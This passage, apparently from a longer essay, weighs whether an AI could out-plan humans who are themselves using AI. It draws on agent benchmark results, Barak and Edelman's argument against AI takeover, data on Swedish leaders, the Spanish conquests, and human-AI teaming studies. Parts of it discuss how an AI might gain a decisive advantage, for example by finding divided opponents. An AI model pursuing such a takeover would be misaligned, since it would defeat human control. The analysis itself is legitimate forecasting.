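| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

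Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those launching one, and 25% of those writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents had trouble with experiment planning and research judgement, and that seemingly finished work sometimes needed substantial correction. OpenAI cautioned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

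These figures imply a much shorter horizon than METR's. With three and six hours as the midpoints of the two ranges, METR's curve fits the October results if agents succeed half the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, less than a tenth of 27 hours. The same curve gives an 80% success rate on tasks of about 17 minutes. Naam's fuller analysis in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam concludes that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing.

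Part of the gap comes from whose time the two organisations count. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam acknowledges that someone who already knows it might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, their familiarity with the project could alone explain most of the difference at 50% success. The rest is probably because office work is messier, as the instructions are often vague and nobody has written a test for the result.

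Other evidence suggests that real work is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Choosing which research to do is closer to strategy than any of these tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports that the researchers who ran the initial training of GPT-6 Astra said people came up with all its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later, some of these researchers developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said that a person came up with the main idea, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

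### Opponents who respond

Checkable tasks suit a machine because it can keep trying until it gets an answer right. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check each answer. After 50 attempts, the model has a 99.5% chance of having found a solution. Without the check, it has to choose one answer, and its chance is still 10%. A firm planning a price war can't try 50 prices in secret and keep the best, because customers and rivals see the first one and react to it. Even a good move can stop working as rivals adapt to it, which doesn't happen with a solution to a programming problem.

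| Test | Who responds to the AI | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Venture tournament | Nobody | Match with the money raised |
| *Vending-Bench* | Simulated suppliers and customers | Success of the business |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Other AI agents | Success of the business |
| *Human vs. Machine* | A simulated adversary | Similarity to expert players |
| METR's original tasks | Nobody | Passing an automatic check |
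| OpenAI's research tasks | Nobody competing | Work finished without help |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that OpenAI's models have also completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test on a simulated company network. The network's designers had not planted a way in.

Of the tests in the table, only the Arena makes competition part of the score. Several AI agents each run a vending machine and compete with one another, so an agent can gain by anticipating the others. A win shows which agent is best, but all of them may share weaknesses that a person would exploit, as amateurs did with KataGo. Stratego and Generals.io pit AI against people who adapt, but the rules of these games never change. Putting experienced shopkeepers in charge of some of the Arena's vending machines would be an inexpensive way to combine the two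 kinds of test, especially if they played enough rounds to learn the agents' habits.

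## Human leaders and people working with AI

People competing against an AI would probably use AI too. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the contest that matters is between an AI and people who use AI. They assume for the sake of argument that a machine could far outperform today's people in many fields and follow plans that last for years. But they argue that by then its human opponents would have excellent AI for writing software, designing machines and securing networks. They imagine a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing with a company run entirely by AI, and doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage.

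### Why an AI engineer might gain more than an AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman divide work by how soon anyone can judge it. Engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds the bridge, and programmers can run tests on a program. They call such goals short-term, along with winning a chess game. A strategy for raising a company's value over ten years is long-term, because nobody can assess it with confidence until the company has tried it.

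The essay's main claim is that better information processing helps less as the planning horizon lengthens. Over short periods, a sophisticated forecast easily beats a simple one. Over longer periods, partly because of chaos, its errors grow until it does no better than a rule of thumb. Engineers and doctors mostly make decisions within the range where extra skill still helps, while chief executives and politicians often have to plan further ahead than that.

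Barak and Edelman also expected long plans to be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and learns from the rewards it gets. Suppose the only reward comes at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. The system will finish a 20-step task 36% of the time, but a 100-step task only 0.6% of the time, so it will hardly ever get a reward to learn from. A company also can't go back to an earlier position and try another move, as a chess program can.

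Barak and Edelman therefore expect people to use AI mainly as an engineer and sometimes as an adviser. An adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and managers could soon see whether the share was rising. An AI chief executive's plan might be more like a queen sacrifice in chess, which can be fully justified only by an enormous tree of moves and replies, so the company's board would have to trust the plan blindly. They see little or no evidence that such plans work outside games.

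One reader replied that a machine would need to find only one such plan that worked. But it would also have to recognise that plan in advance. Another reader pointed out that scientists make long-term plans too. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. Many companies, by contrast, plan only as far as the next quarter.

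Part of the argument about training is out of date. In 2022 reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but developers have since used it widely for code and mathematics, and the best public models have reached task time horizons of up to 27 hours. Developers can also start with easy versions of a task, as the Generals.io researchers did when they put the two generals close together. But most of METR's tasks are short-term by the essay's definition, because a computer can check the answers. The results are evidence that long sequences of steps are easier to learn than Barak and Edelman expected, but the tasks hardly test whether a better thinker makes a better ten-year plan.

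### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman reason that if information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of intelligence scores. For evidence, they use scores from the Swedish army, which tested nearly all young men at about 18. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) provides these figures, along with leadership scores that army psychologists based on interviews about qualities such as perseverance and emotional stability.

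| Men born 1951–1980 | Intelligence | Leadership | Average earnings in 2011 (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568,000 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |

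Both scores run from 1 to 9, with 5 in the middle, and each point is half a standard deviation. In intelligence, the heads of large firms are about 0.85 standard deviations above the middle, and doctors are about 1.2 above it. These are equivalent to IQs of about 113 for the heads of large firms and 118 for doctors.

Barak and Edelman's table omits the leadership scores, on which the heads of large firms rank first. Companies evidently look for more than intelligence. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used the army's records on 1.3 million men to estimate how much each trait counts towards becoming a chief executive. Personality accounted for 58% of the weight, intelligence 31% and height 12%. An extra centimetre of height helped about as much as 0.9 IQ points, though height presumably doesn't improve a company's strategy. A board that weighs traits this way will choose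 less intelligent people than a medical school that selects mainly on grades, even if more intelligent executives always make better plans.

The essay answers that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would probably already have hired cleverer ones if those were worth having. But this assumes boards can tell who plans well, and the essay also says that people often disagree about how good a chief executive was, even afterwards.

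The data also contain some evidence against the essay. The heads of larger firms tend to be more intelligent, and they presumably make the most far-reaching decisions. Adams and colleagues found that 17% of the men running the largest companies were in the top 4% for intelligence, about four times their share of the population. The test can't identify the top 0.1%, because its highest score covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean.

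A better test would be whether companies perform better under more intelligent leaders. Adams and colleagues looked at executives who had moved between firms, which helps separate the executive's effect from the company's. Intelligence, personality and height explained very little of the differences in how these executives ran their firms or how well the firms did. This supports Barak and Edelman, but even a small effect on performance could be valuable, since a plan that adds 1% to the value of a 10 billion kronor company is worth 100 million kronor.

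The hardest step in the argument is extrapolating from people to machines. In the Swedish data, the average doctor and the average head of a large firm differ by five IQ points, and nearly everyone falls within a few dozen points of everyone else. A machine that could read every contract a company had ever signed, then compare a thousand plans overnight, would differ from all of them by far more. The Swedish scores cover too narrow a range to predict how much those abilities would help.

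### Cortés and Pizarro

Some historical cases support the opposite view, that a small group with an advantage can defeat a much larger power. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby.

Planning was only one of the Spaniards' advantages. They also had steel, horses and guns, which their opponents had never faced. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new Aztec emperor. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had only just won a civil war. In the final siege of the Aztec capital, roughly 900 Spaniards fought beside many tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs.

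Battles between Spaniards are better evidence about strategy, because both sides had the same weapons and similar resistance to disease. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés, with about three times as many men as Cortés could bring against him. Cortés bribed some of them, attacked at night and won, and most of the defeated soldiers then joined him. Eight years later, Narváez left his ships and led about 300 men into the interior of Florida. Only four of them reached Mexico. This is a tiny sample, but it suggests that a commander's decisions could matter a great deal even when equipment was the same.

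Finding allies was probably Cortés's greatest strategic achievement, though he didn't create the hatred that made it possible. He also made serious mistakes. In the summer of 1520 an uprising drove him from the capital and killed hundreds of his men, and he recovered only because Tlaxcala took him back. Cortés and Pizarro are also famous because they won, while most people have never heard of the expeditions that failed.

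The Spaniards had inherited more technology than the people they conquered, but they were not more intelligent. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that accumulated knowledge has mattered more than individual brilliance. In their example, Newton could do more than Archimedes because he lived later. An AI would start with much the same published knowledge as its opponents, so it would have to create a technological lead before it could use one, though it might find divided opponents much sooner.

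### What people gain from AI

Whether people with AI could match an AI opponent depends partly on how well they use their own AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

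| | Experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 | Generative AI, as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But on average, the stronger partner, whether the person or the AI, would have done better alone than the team did.

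*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 in the earlier collection showed no clear effect in either direction, which gave some reason to expect improvement. The newer figure of −0.35 makes a lasting improvement look less likely, though it rests on only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The comparison also holds the teams to a slightly too high standard, because whichever partner scored higher in an experiment may have been lucky.

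In the 2024 collection, the result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the team did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One research group had used the same set-up for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
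| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If people and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right about 95% of the time on birds and 88% on reviews. The bird teams therefore got most of the possible gain, while the review teams were less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. People who can barely tell a fake review from a real one can't tell when the AI is wrong either. Similarly, in the venture tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave a worse result than Gemini's ranking alone.

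Better teamwork might reduce these losses. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 collection. In the newer collection, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments may explain this. People may also need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most of the research gave people little chance to learn, for example through feedback on whether their decisions were right. Teams that got this feedback seemed to do somewhat better, but the evidence is tentative.

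### The decline of mixed teams in chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with machines that kept improving. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player consults a program. Between 2005 and 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that mixed teams outperformed both the best people and the best programs, even though the programs were already superhuman. Players said they had learned where their own judgement was better than their program's.

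Skill at ordinary chess was a poor predictor of skill at playing with a program. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional, mixed human-program and program-only tournaments. The abilities that helped in the last two formats were unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess ability. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, describe how the human contribution shifted from choosing moves to choosing and tuning the programs.

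That contribution shrank as programs improved. Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022 that there seemed to have been no major advanced chess tournament since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the human partner was no longer needed. Ciancarini and Pareschi explain that a person paired with a far stronger program has many more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them.

Suppose a person corrects half of an AI's mistakes but also overrules 2% of its good decisions. If the AI gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the person corrects 50 and spoils 18, so the two together do better than the AI alone. If a later AI gets only 10 wrong, the same person corrects 5 and spoils about 20. The AI now does better alone, even though the person's judgement is as good as before. To be useful again, the person would have to overrule fewer than about one in 200 of the AI's good decisions.

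In principle, a human partner may still have something to add. Shoresh built teams from the chess engine Leela and Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found a large potential gain from combining them, even when one was much stronger. But that gain depends on knowing which partner to follow in each position. In a real team, the person has to make that choice and may not be able to.

### Learning from the machine

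People can also learn from a machine and then play without it. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gradual spread of early chess computers to measure their effect on players. The computers improved people's chess by giving them practice when human partners were scarce. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit those mistakes. A general who trained only against an AI might have the same problem with human enemies.

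Chess programs much stronger than humans can teach even the best players. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment by Lisa Schut and colleagues, who searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that were absent from human games but simple enough to teach. Four elite grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these ideas, and afterwards did better on similar positions. These players were among the hardest people to teach anything about chess, though the sample was very small.

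Go players seem to have learned from AI on a larger scale. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better moves and tried more new ideas, though they did not catch up with the programs. It isn't certain how much of the improvement came from understanding and how much from memorising the openings the programs play most often.

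### Advice that people can't judge

Barak and Edelman argue on theoretical grounds that people could use advice they would never have thought of, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, although it took humanity thousands of years to discover. If an AI proposes a new alloy, engineers can make some and test it, even if they don't understand how the AI found it.

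Strategic advice is harder to check because much of it concerns what other people will do. An explanation may help, but it may also persuade people to accept bad advice. In the 2024 review, explanations from the AI made no significant difference. In the newer review, working with an AI improved people's performance more when the AI gave explanations, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar improvement over the better of the person or the AI working alone.

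People who can't judge the advice could simply follow it. If their AI is as good as their opponent's, they should roughly keep pace, apart from any time they spend approving its decisions. Their own planning ability would then contribute little, and the result would depend on whose AI is better. People would still choose the goals, and they may know things the AI doesn't, such as how far to trust an ally they have worked with for years. If their AI can do only short-term work, they have to supply the long-range plan themselves, and they would keep pace only if Barak and Edelman are right that a machine has little advantage in long-range planning.

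The planning horizon also affects how quickly people can learn whether to trust an AI's judgment or their own. An army that lets an AI choose its supply routes finds out within days whether the trucks arrived, and after a few hundred trips its officers will know when to overrule the AI. A government that asks an AI whether to start a ten-year shipbuilding programme has only one case to learn from, and by the time it finds out whether the advice was good, it will probably be using a different AI.
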